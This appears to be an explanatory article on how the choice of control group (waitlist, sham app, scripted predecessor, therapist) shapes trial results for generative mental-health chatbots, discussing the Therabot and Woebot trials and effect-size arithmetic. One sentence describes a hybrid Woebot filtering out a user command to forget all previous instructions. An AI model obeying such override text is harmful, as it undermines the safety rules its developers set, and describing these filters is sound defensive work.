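# Choosing the comparison baseline when testing a generative model against the scripted system it replaces

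## What does a comparison baseline do in a trial of a generative system?

A comparison baseline is the condition that researchers compare a new system against to measure its effect. In a trial of a chatbot for depression, the baseline could be a waiting list, a self-help workbook, a therapist, or the older chatbot that a clinic already runs. Some participants use the new chatbot, the others get the baseline, and the result is the difference in outcomes between the two groups. The same chatbot can therefore appear very effective or nearly useless, depending on the baseline.

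The choice of baseline matters a great deal for generative systems, in which a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) composes each reply while the user waits. Many of these systems replace scripted ones, whose replies people wrote in advance. Companies, schools and health services have to decide whether the replacement is worthwhile, and a trial that compares the new system with a waiting list doesn't settle that question.

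### Why a before-and-after improvement is not an effect

Suppose 200 people with depression use a chatbot for eight weeks, and their average score on a symptom questionnaire falls by six points. Some of that fall would have happened without the chatbot.

About 54% of young people with symptoms of depression or anxiety recover within a year without specific treatment, according to *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). The share is smaller over the few months that a trial usually lasts. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites earlier work by Whiteford and colleagues in which 23% of untreated cases of depression remitted within three months and 32% within six.

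Scores also fall because of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average when they retake a test. Any questionnaire score reflects both a person's usual level and luck, such as a bad night or a misread question. People with very high scores are more likely than others to have had bad luck that day, and the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat. Because patients tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, even a treatment that does nothing will usually seem to help, as *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains.

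In the simplest model of this drift, the expected second score is the group average plus *r* times the distance of the first score from that average, where *r* is the correlation between two tests of the same people. Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, give a reliability of 0.78 for a common depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 54. If we use that as *r* and assume, for illustration, a group average of 15, someone who scores 25 should score about 15 + 0.78 × 10 = 22.8 the next time, a fall of 2.2 points with no treatment. Trials that admit only people above a cut-off make the problem worse, because they let in people whose scores were too high by chance and exclude people whose scores were too low.

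Being studied also changes people's answers. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, collect evidence that people report stronger negative feelings at the start of a study than later on, for no apparent reason. They also describe how people can interpret an anxiety question differently once they have worked out what the questionnaire is about. They mention some competing evidence on the early peak, and they write mainly about studies that question people several times a day, so it's unclear how much applies to a trial with two or three questionnaires. People may also behave differently simply because researchers are watching them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies that set out to measure it. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials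 of Alcohol Brief Interventions* reports the review's conclusion that the effect exists but nobody can say with confidence how large it is.

Huhn and colleagues measured how much symptoms changed before treatment in 8,744 patients of an internet clinic in Stockholm. They followed patients from the day they referred themselves to the day they first logged in for treatment, a median wait of 51 days. Among the 3,452 patients who came for depression, the average score fell from 25.5 to 23.1 before treatment began. Insomnia scores fell by more, relative to their spread, but scores on one of the two social anxiety questionnaires didn't fall at all.

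Slow natural recovery can't explain most of this drop in depression. Patients who waited longer didn't improve a good deal more, and the team estimated that waiting time accounted for less than a fifth of the drop. The data don't show which faster process was responsible, whether regression to the mean, the effect of answering questions, or relief at finally talking to a clinician. Most of the drop seems to occur regardless of how much time passes, so a study that measures users at sign-up and again a few weeks later can't avoid it by being short.

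People in trials also improve without the treatment being tested. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, pooled 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and examined the 11,803 people who did not get the treatment being tested. Within eight weeks, their symptoms had fallen by about 0.36 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average). Some of these people were receiving ordinary care or information, which may have caused part of the improvement. But a chatbot company that had measured the same change in its own users, without a comparison group, would probably have attributed it to the chatbot.

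### Control groups, random assignment and the standardised mean difference

A trial needs a control group of people from the same population who get the baseline over the same period. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration issued for drug trials, describes the control group's purpose as separating the treatment's effects from those of other factors. Nobody can directly observe how the treated people would have fared without the treatment or with a different one, so the control group's results serve as an estimate.

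The comparison group is a good stand-in only if the two groups are alike at the start, so researchers assign participants at random. If participants chose for themselves, the people keenest on chatbots would pick the chatbot, and keen people might recover faster whatever they used. Random assignment removes such systematic differences, including those nobody thought to measure. The two groups then recover naturally, drift towards the average and get used to the questionnaire at about the same rate, so subtracting one group's improvement from the other's cancels out these effects.

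Any difference between the groups in a trial can contribute to the difference in their outcomes. Drug trials can give the control group an identical-looking pill, so that nobody knows who is getting what. In trials of psychological treatment, as Tong and colleagues point out, participants know their group as soon as they hear the assignment. People given a new chatbot expect to feel better, while people on a waiting list have no reason to. A waitlist comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effects of expectation and attention, as Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) explain in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

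Researchers need a common unit as well, because a three-point gap means one thing on a 54-point questionnaire and another on a 21-point one. They usually report a standardised mean difference, often under the letters *d* or *g*:

standardised mean difference = (average outcome with the new system − average outcome with the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

When the outcome is improvement, a positive value means the new system did better. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The denominator, the standard deviation, gets too little scrutiny. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, warns in its handbook that two trials with the same true gap in points will produce different standardised values if one recruited more varied people. A three-point gap gives a value of 0.50 when the standard deviation is 6 and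 0.33 when it is 9.

### How scripted, generative and hybrid systems produce a reply

Imagine that a user types: "I snapped at my boss today and I can't stop thinking about it."

A scripted system matches each message to a category. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* describes a chatbot for people in recovery from substance use disorder. In Suzy's original version, users either pressed a menu button or typed freely, and software detected keywords and sent the conversation down the matching branch. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, was more elaborate. According to its maker, Woebot Health, the conversation followed something like a very complex decision tree, with classifiers (programs that sort a message into one of several categories) at some of the forks. Staff writers wrote every line, and clinicians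 reviewed them. A system of this type might classify the message about the boss as "work stress" and reply with a line written for that category. Everyone whose message is put in that category at that point in the conversation gets a line from the same set, and the developer can read the whole set before release.

A fully generative system has no stock of prewritten replies. The software passes the user's message to a language model, together with the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. The model calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The reply may mention the boss, the snapping and something the user wrote ten minutes earlier, and it may differ if the user sends the same message again. Nobody reads it before the user does, so developers worry about bad advice and made-up facts.

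Hybrid systems keep a script and let a language model write or interpret some of the messages. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describe one such system, an experimental version of Woebot. A classifier first checks the user's message for signs of intent to harm oneself or others. If it finds any, the user sees an option to view helplines and the message is not sent to the language model. Another model checks that the message is on topic. If it isn't, as with gibberish or a command to forget all previous instructions, the system returns the user to the exercise. The language model receives only messages that pass both checks, along with rules such as not to diagnose or give medical advice. It drafts a reply, and other software checks the draft's format and looks for banned words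 before the user sees it.

The script decides what happens next. The system restates the problem, asks whether it has understood correctly, and moves on to an exercise in challenging negative thoughts. The sentence about the boss would be new, but the conversation would follow much the same steps as in the scripted version. A trial of a hybrid like this one against its own script therefore mostly tests the new wording, and it would be hard to justify applying the result to a chatbot that improvises the whole conversation.

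Product labels are a poor guide to which kind of system a trial tested. Woebot Health remarked that people widely described Woebot as "AI-powered" although it ran on rules. The label was technically defensible, since classifiers are a form of machine learning, but it obscured the fact that the software only chose among sentences that humans had written. Scripted dialogue of this kind was normal before 2023. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 92.5% of mental health chatbots relied exclusively on decision trees for their dialogue. Golden and Aboujaoude also list Woebot, Wysa and Tess as scripted systems, and note that Wysa has since added generative elements inside a fixed framework.

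The confusion persists in the research literature. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) surveys 14 reviews of chatbot studies. It lists all ten studies from one review, which covered Woebot, Wysa and Youper, under "AI-driven". Someone who reads that "AI chatbots" reduce depression may well be reading about decision trees, the systems that generative ones are now supposed to improve on.

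### The baselines and the question behind each

Researchers have a handful of baselines to choose from, and each one turns the trial into a test of something different.

| Baseline | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Waitlist or nothing | Do people do better with the system than they would without it over the same weeks? |
| Workbook or other plain material | Does the system do more than similar advice on a page? |
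| Scripted predecessor | Does the new version do better than the one it would replace? |
| Human professional | How does the system compare with a trained person who does the same job? |
| Another model, such as a general-purpose chatbot | Does this system do better than a different language model that people could use instead? |

Reviewers don't always distinguish between these. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) sorted control groups into "blank", "book" and "human". None of these categories covers another chatbot, although they set out to compare two kinds of chatbot.

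An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can change a result. A large trial randomly assigns people with depression to four groups. After eight weeks, average scores have fallen by 6 points with a generative chatbot, 5.5 with its scripted predecessor, 6.5 with a human therapist and 3 on a waitlist. The standard deviation is 6.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Average fall with the baseline | Generative chatbot's lead | Standardised mean difference |
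|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted predecessor | 5.5 points | 0.5 points | +0.08 |
| Human therapist | 6.5 points | −0.5 points | −0.08 |
| Waitlist | 3 points | 3 points | +0.50 |

The chatbot and its users are the same in every row. With no control group, its maker could divide the 6-point fall by the standard deviation of 6 and report an improvement of a full standard deviation. Against the waitlist, the maker could truthfully report a moderate effect, but so could the maker of the old script, which leads the waitlist by 2.5 points, or +0.42. Of the 6 points, 3 also occurred on the waitlist, the script already delivered another 2.5, and the remaining half point came with the new version.

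Real reviews show the same pattern, though less neatly. Tong and colleagues cite a review by Mohr and colleagues of psychological treatments for depression, in which treatments showed the largest advantage over waitlists or usual care and the smallest over active alternatives.

People who ask whether a chatbot "works" may be asking any of three questions. One is whether it works at all. The waitlist row in the example shows that it does, by 3 points, although some of that difference may come from participants expecting to improve. A workbook would be a tougher comparison, because its readers also have something to do and some reason to hope they will improve.

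Whether the chatbot is an improvement depends on what a service offers now. A student counselling service that can offer nothing for the next two months stands to gain 3 points per student. A clinic that already runs the scripted version stands to gain half a point, which it has to weigh against the cost of the new system and the risk of sending replies that nobody has read. For a clinic with enough therapists, the chatbot is slightly worse but might still be attractive if it costs far less. Making that case requires a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than an old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The result means little unless the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from a useless one.

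"What does the generative part add?" is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The half-point lead over the script answers it only if the two versions differ in nothing except how they produce their replies. Campellone and colleagues said they compared their hybrid with a rule-based version of the same product to isolate the generative element. If the new version in the example had also gained daily reminders and two extra exercises, the half point would measure the effect of the whole package, and the language model might have contributed all of it or none. That would be enough for a clinic deciding whether to upgrade, since it would be buying the package, but not for a researcher who wanted to know what language models do for people with depression. The researcher would also need a much larger trial, because a difference of 0.08 is far harder to tell from chance than one of 0.50.

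## What does a comparison with a waitlist or no treatment show?

People on a trial's waitlist get nothing from the researchers until the trial ends, when they get the treatment. A waitlist costs little and is still the most common baseline for mental health apps. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) pooled 169 trials with 167 comparison groups, of which 60 were waitlists, 23 received usual care and 20 received no intervention. The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot also used a waitlist.

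### The Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College began building Therabot, a language model further trained on therapy dialogues written by experts, in 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published a trial of it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults across the United States through ads on Meta's platforms. Participants had clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist.

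For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to talk to it. They could use it for another four weeks without prompts. Those who used the app sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours on it. Staff read the chatbot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

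The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the paper, gives the results by condition. Scores on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, range from 0 to 27. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Condition | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (average fall in points) | 6.13 with Therabot, 2.63 on the waitlist | 7.93 with Therabot, 4.22 on the waitlist |
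| Generalised anxiety (standardised mean difference) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns (standardised mean difference) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Therabot's users did better on every measure at both times, and only seven people dropped out. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) correctly described the chatbot as "more effective than a waitlist control". The size of the advantage is uncertain because the intervals are wide. For weight concerns at eight weeks, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to very large.

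Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own symptoms. The researchers tried to keep in touch with both groups equally, which limits one source of bias, but the waitlist group didn't get the six hours of conversation that the Therabot group had. Being on the waitlist meant going without Therabot, but not everyone on it went without care. About 27% of the trial's participants were already receiving some kind of treatment when it began.

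### What the "51% reduction" leaves out

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, instead led with changes in the Therabot group alone after eight weeks. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder.

By then, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 on the waitlist, a difference of 3.71 points. The waitlist's fall was 53% as large as Therabot's. If 7.93 points is the 51% fall in the headline, the Therabot group's starting score was about 15.5. Random assignment makes it likely that the waitlist started at about the same level, in which case its scores fell by roughly 27%. A fall of 51% with Therabot and 27% without it is still a good result, though less exciting than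 the headline figure alone.

People on a waitlist can improve a lot through natural recovery and regression to the mean. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that spontaneous change accounts for about 35% of the improvement in depression, based on trials that included an untreated group.

The table also shows that most of Therabot's lead over the waitlist arose in the first four weeks, when it reached 3.50 points. Over the next four weeks, after the daily prompts stopped, scores fell by another 1.80 points with Therabot and 1.59 on the waitlist, so the lead grew by only 0.21 points. Perhaps people had learned what they could from the app by then, or perhaps they used it less. A burst of optimism about a new treatment could also produce this pattern.

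The paper also notes that a fall of five points or more on the PHQ-9 counts as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group's average fall is large enough at both dates, but its lead over the waitlist is less than five points each time. The five-point rule is meant for judging whether one patient has changed, so a smaller lead isn't necessarily meaningless. Still, it's a mistake to credit the chatbot with the whole 7.93-point fall, because the waitlist group improved too.

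### The claim that Therabot matched human therapy

Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said in the announcement that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". No therapist took part in the trial, so his claim relies on results from other studies with other patients. The claim can also be read in two ways.

One claim is that symptoms fell about as much with Therabot as they do in therapy. This comparison has the same flaw as the 51% figure, because both declines include natural recovery.

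The other reading is that Therabot's lead over its control group was about as large as therapy's lead over its own. That's a better comparison, but only if the control groups are alike. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials of therapy for adults. Therapy's average lead was 0.95 standard deviations over waitlists and 0.63 over usual care. A chatbot that led a waitlist by 0.8 would look worse than therapy if compared with the first figure and better if compared with the second. The first comparison is the fair one because both leads come from waitlist trials. Even then, therapy's true effect is uncertain. The average lead across all 333 trials was 0.77, but it dropped to 0.43 when the team adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing trials to go unpublished.

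The announcement also reported that users trusted Therabot about as much as patients trust a therapist. Users rated their working relationship with it at 3.59 on average on a standard questionnaire, close to the ratings that therapy patients give in other studies. But no one in this trial rated both Therabot and a therapist, and people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot trial may be more easily pleased by a chatbot than other people are. Heinz and colleagues called for a trial against in-person therapy of equal length.

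### ChatGPT, Tetris and the digital placebo effect

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, raised a different objection. In a New York Times article, which The Star ran as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, he pointed out that the trial couldn't show whether chatting with ChatGPT, or even playing Tetris, would have helped as much. Jacobson answered that the comparison group was "reasonable enough", because most people with mental health conditions aren't in treatment. He said he hoped future trials would compare the chatbot with human therapists.

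Torous wanted to know what caused the improvement. If any absorbing activity on a phone would have produced it, the therapy dialogues that the Dartmouth team spent years writing were unnecessary. Jacobson wanted to know whether giving Therabot to a person with depression and no therapist would help. A waitlist comparison comes much closer to answering Jacobson's question.

It still isn't a complete answer, because people without a therapist can now use ChatGPT or an older therapy app. Jacobson's argument was stronger when they had no such alternatives. If either would have helped as much as Therabot, then Therabot adds little even for the people he has in mind.

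Torous's remark about Tetris reflects the digital placebo effect, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes as improvement that comes from people's belief that a digital treatment works. Some writers also include the benefit of having something to do and a routine to follow. A waitlist offers none of this, so all of it counts towards the treatment's lead. To remove the effect, researchers need a comparison app that looks as good, is as easy to use and comes with the same promises.

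Some trials have used such sham apps, which usually keep the app's design but replace the treatment inside it, for instance by swapping therapy exercises for general information about health and lifestyle. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 of these trials and found that depression scores improved by 0.44 standard deviations among people who got the sham. The same team's earlier review, *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (2025), found an improvement in anxiety of 0.28 standard deviations.

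The 0.44 improvement with sham apps is a before-and-after change, so it includes natural recovery and regression to the mean as well as any placebo effect. People on the waitlists that Cuijpers and colleagues studied improved by 0.37 without an app. Subtracting 0.37 from 0.44 wouldn't isolate the placebo effect, because more than half of the sham-app trials recruited people who weren't patients, and people with milder symptoms improved less. Measuring the placebo effect would take a trial that randomly assigned some people to a sham app and others to nothing.

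In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, another generative chatbot, for ten weeks without a control group. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations. The team acknowledged that spontaneous recovery or placebo effects could be responsible, but argued that the fall was well above 0.28, their figure for the placebo effect of digital treatments.

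That benchmark is probably too low. It matches the 2025 estimate for anxiety, but the later estimate for depression is 0.44. People with high starting scores also improved more with a sham, and the Ash study admitted only people who scored at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire. Participants also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excluded anyone who quit right away. Ash may well work, but comparing it with a waitlist would have been a much better test than using a benchmark from other trials.

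### Whether waiting makes people worse

People on a waitlist don't get the hope and attention that come with treatment. A more serious criticism is that being on a waitlist makes people do worse than they otherwise would, so the treatment looks better by comparison. Psychologists call harm caused by expectation a nocebo effect, the reverse of a placebo effect.

Furukawa and colleagues compared waitlists with no treatment in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014), using 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression with 2,730 participants. Some trials had used waitlists, and others had used "no treatment" groups, whose members knew that the trial would never treat them. The team used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two conditions indirectly through trials that tested each against a common third. People in the no-treatment groups seemed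 to do better than people promised therapy later, with 2.9 times the odds of a good response.

This evidence was weak, because the difference disappeared when the team tried to adjust for publication bias, and there were too few high-quality trials to analyse separately. Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) later published a larger analysis, *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, which combined 123 trials with 12,596 participants. The ratio shrank to 1.93, but the estimate was more precise, with an interval from 1.30 to 2.86. Waitlists also did worse than psychological placebos (2.03) and dummy pills (2.66). If 16% of people on a waitlist respond, about the rate that Cuijpers and colleagues found, a ratio of 1.93 implies that about 27% would respond with no treatment.

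*The Other Side of the Coin* discusses two possible reasons why waiting would hurt. People on a waitlist may expect to stay unwell, and they may give up their own ways of coping because proper help is coming. Someone who has been told to expect nothing has more reason to start running, call a friend or find a therapist.

Cuijpers and colleagues looked for this effect in their 333 trials. Therapy had a larger lead over waitlists than over usual care, mostly because controls improved less on waitlists (0.37 standard deviations) than with usual care (0.64). Patients in therapy improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial, 1.52 standard deviations where the control was a waitlist and 1.44 where it was usual care. The researchers concluded that waitlists artificially suppress improvement and that trials of therapy for adult depression should avoid them.

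The numbers don't quite support the word "artificially". Usual care often includes a doctor, and sometimes medication or counselling, so people may improve more with it simply because it helps them. The gap between the two kinds of control group was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for publication bias. Comparing a waitlist with no treatment is a better test of whether waiting does harm, but that evidence comes mainly from combining different trials, which may have recruited different kinds of people. Waitlists probably hold some people back, but nobody has a firm estimate of how much.

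In some trials, people on the waitlist have got worse. *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating* reports that binge-eating episodes on the waitlist rose from an average of 14 to 18 in six weeks, and the researchers warned that this may have inflated the app's apparent effect. In the Therabot trial, people on the waitlist improved a good deal on depression scores. But the trial can't rule out that they would have improved more if they hadn't been waiting for a chatbot, in which case being on the waitlist caused part of Therabot's 3.71-point lead.

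### Results by type of control across 176 app trials

If waitlists make treatments look more effective than they are, apps should show their largest effects in trials that use waitlists. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. Torous, the critic of the Therabot trial, was a co-author. Across all types of control, apps outperformed the comparison by an average of 0.28 standard deviations for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. For depression, that means about 11 or 12 people have to use an app for one more of them to benefit than in the control group.

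According to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, 60% of the trials used an inactive control, meaning a waitlist or questionnaires only, while 23% used a placebo app and 11% used usual care. That article and The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* both report that apps outperformed inactive controls by more than they outperformed placebo apps or usual care. For anxiety, this pattern appeared only in trials that had anxiety as their main target. Researchers who build a placebo app may also run stricter trials in other ways, so the type of control may not explain the whole difference.

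The apps' advantage disappeared when they were compared with another real treatment. In eight comparisons for depression, apps did slightly worse than face-to-face treatment or web programmes, by 0.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight comparisons are too few to show that apps are as good as the alternatives. But someone who had read only waitlist trials would probably expect apps to do better than they did here.

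### When a waitlist is the right baseline

The ethical objection to waitlists is that they keep treatment from people who are ill. On the strictest reading of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, researchers may leave a group untreated only if the illness is minor and no effective therapy is available, according to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* also calls waitlists in depression trials unethical, because effective treatments exist.

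However, an existing treatment may be out of a particular patient's reach. A two-month waitlist takes nothing away from someone who would otherwise have spent those months without help. This defence works only if participants stay free to seek care elsewhere and the researchers watch for people in danger. It also fails if waiting discourages people from looking after themselves, since the trial would then leave them worse off than if they had never joined.

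A waitlist is a realistic baseline when patients would otherwise wait for care. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, where long waits for non-urgent care are normal. A clinic there could reasonably test whether a chatbot helps patients during the wait.

Such a clinic should recruit people who are in the queue. *Evaluation of Two Web-Based Interventions (REMOTION and Res-Up!)* tested two web programmes with people waiting for outpatient psychotherapy. On most outcomes, neither programme did better than the control group, although Res-Up! had earlier shown benefits among volunteers from the general population. Therabot's participants answered online advertisements, so its advantage over a waitlist may not hold for patients waiting to see a therapist at a clinic.

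A delayed start also suits a government or charity that is deciding whether to offer an app to people who have little access to care. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) randomly assigned 1,964 distressed Mexican women to free use of Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot, or to a group that got the app six months later. Over those six months, mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations more in the group offered the app than in the group that waited.

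The women could also seek other care, and those with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month. This makes the chatbot's own effect harder to isolate, though the researchers estimate that the extra therapy explains only a small part of the gain. A health ministry would count that therapy as part of the app's effect, because it wants to know what happens when people get the app, including what they do next.

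Waitlists are also useful early in a treatment's development, when the main worry is that it might do nothing at all. Michopoulos and colleagues accept weak controls at that stage but recommend stronger ones for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. By that standard, the Dartmouth team's choice was defensible, since nobody had yet run a randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Developers who want to confirm that such a system works now need a stronger control. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, a protocol from researchers in Norway, describes a planned trial that will compare two ordinary mental health apps with a matched placebo app in 1,000 participants.

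## Does the generative version beat the scripted version of the same product?

A company that already runs a scripted chatbot can use it as the control for a generative one. It can put a language model into the product, change as little else as possible, and randomly assign new users to the old or new version. Because both versions look the same, hope and attention should help both groups about equally, which makes the scripted version much harder to beat than a waitlist.

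In trials comparing the two, the language model has often interpreted what people said more accurately or sounded more natural than the script. The evidence that people were better off as a result is much weaker.

### Woebot against its own script

In October 2023, Campellone and colleagues recruited 160 American adults who had never used Woebot. They randomly assigned 81 to use a version of Woebot with generative elements and 79 to use the rules-based version for two weeks. Participants didn't need to have depression or anxiety to join.

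Both versions had the same few features and followed the same script. People did the exercise in challenging negative thoughts or, if they were in a good mood, listed three things they were grateful for.

| Outcome | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that users agreed Woebot had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
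| Bond with Woebot at the end (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The gap in understanding is far too large to be luck, but the measure was lenient. Woebot restated each problem and asked users whether the restatement was right, and the researchers counted how often they said yes. In the paper's own example, a user reports a stressful day and feeling depressed, and Woebot replies that the stress of the day seems to have left them feeling down, which would be hard to disagree with. A model that paraphrases what it has just read is much less likely to be plainly wrong than a classifier that has to choose between "work" and "relationships", so the 98% reflects cautious wording as well as understanding.

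The scripted version got the user's problem wrong almost one time in three, yet its users were just as satisfied and used it more. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may have been more efficient, since it understood people in fewer exchanges. But dividing exchanges by sessions gives about 25 per session with the generative version and 27 with the script, so most of the gap in use arose because people opened the scripted version more often. They may have liked it better, or come back because they hadn't got what they wanted the first time. A few very talkative users could also have raised the average, because the number of exchanges varied enormously from person to person.

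### Two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version

The researchers didn't tell participants which version they had, and asked them to guess. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, against 34% in the scripted group. These figures don't show that people could recognise a language model, because they would be the same if 66% of each group guessed that they had the generative version.

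Participants apparently couldn't tell which version they had. In the scripted group, 34% guessed correctly, so if everyone gave one answer or the other, 66% believed they were talking to the generative version. The same share of the generative group believed this. Across the whole trial, people were right about half the time, as expected by chance. Most people in both groups guessed "generative", perhaps because the researchers had asked about their attitudes to AI at the start.

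Expectations were about equal in the two groups, so they can't explain much of any difference between the groups, or hide one.

The guesses also show that users noticed little difference between the two versions. Woebot Health reported in a post about the trial that more than half of the participants had never used ChatGPT, which left many with little idea of what a generative chatbot should feel like. People today have far more experience with language models and might spot the script more easily, which would make a repeat of the trial harder to blind.

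### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

Finding no difference doesn't show that the two versions are equal. The researchers said they hadn't recruited enough people to test for differences, and they published only descriptive figures. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives the half-point difference in satisfaction a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4 points in the script's favour to 1.4 points in the generative version's favour, or −0.39 to +0.23 standard deviations. The trial therefore makes a large improvement in satisfaction unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one.

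Symptoms matter more than satisfaction, but there is even less evidence about them. The published paper reports no symptom scores. Only Woebot Health's post mentions them, saying that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, and that the study was too small to detect one. Averaged across all kinds of control group, apps for depression have an advantage of 0.28 standard deviations. If the generative version had an advantage that large over the scripted one, a trial with 80 people per group would still miss it more often than not. The true gain from changing how a working product writes its replies is probably smaller.

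Two weeks is also a short time to change anyone's mood, as the company pointed out. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from late 2022, is very weak by today's standards. A newer model would write better replies, but it could hardly improve on 98% agreement, so any further benefit to people would have to come from something other than restating their problems correctly.

All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which also paid for the trial, but an outside firm recruited the participants and randomly assigned them. The company owned both versions, so it had no obvious reason to favor one. It had a reason to want its safety measures to succeed, though, and its own staff judged them. They read all 2,207 messages the model generated and found none that broke the company's rules. They noted four odd messages, three of which were replies in Spanish to a user who had typed something in Spanish.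 In the fourth, a user mentioned being hungover, and Woebot replied that this could mean "having a good time and creating memories". An outside reviewer might have judged that reply more harshly, since it came from a mental health app.

Zero failures in 2,207 messages is a good result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 700. A service that sends thousands of messages a day could therefore have some failures.

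### Why better understanding didn't make people happier with Woebot

The company offered several explanations. The language model may have had too small a part in the conversation. People may not yet be able to tell generated text from scripted text. They may also find an imperfect conversation empathic, because asking "Am I hearing you correctly?" shows care even if the bot guessed wrong. Finally, clinicians had already refined the exercises for years, and the exercises depend mostly on the user's effort, so a more capable bot may add little to them.

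The results best fit the idea that asking is itself empathic, since users of the scripted version often corrected it but didn't hold its mistakes against it. Researchers could test this by removing the checking question from both versions. The script's mistakes would then go uncorrected, and its ratings should fall further than the generative version's.

The argument about refined exercises is plausible too, though the company has an interest in making it because its staff wrote the exercises. It implies that a generative version of the same exercises would never reduce symptoms much more than the script, however good the model became. The company expected language models to help with engagement instead, and with choosing the right technique for each person, but the engagement results in its own trial slightly favored the script.

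Another possible explanation is that each participant saw only one version. Satisfaction questionnaires measure whether people are content with what they got, and someone who has never seen the better version has no reason to mark down the worse one. If this explanation is right, the two versions could differ in ways that people would notice at once after trying both.

### Rephrasing and counselling in a diet chatbot

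The Woebot trial changed several things at once, because the model interpreted messages as well as writing them. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the model's contributions one at a time, in a chatbot that reads people's food diaries and comments on their diet.

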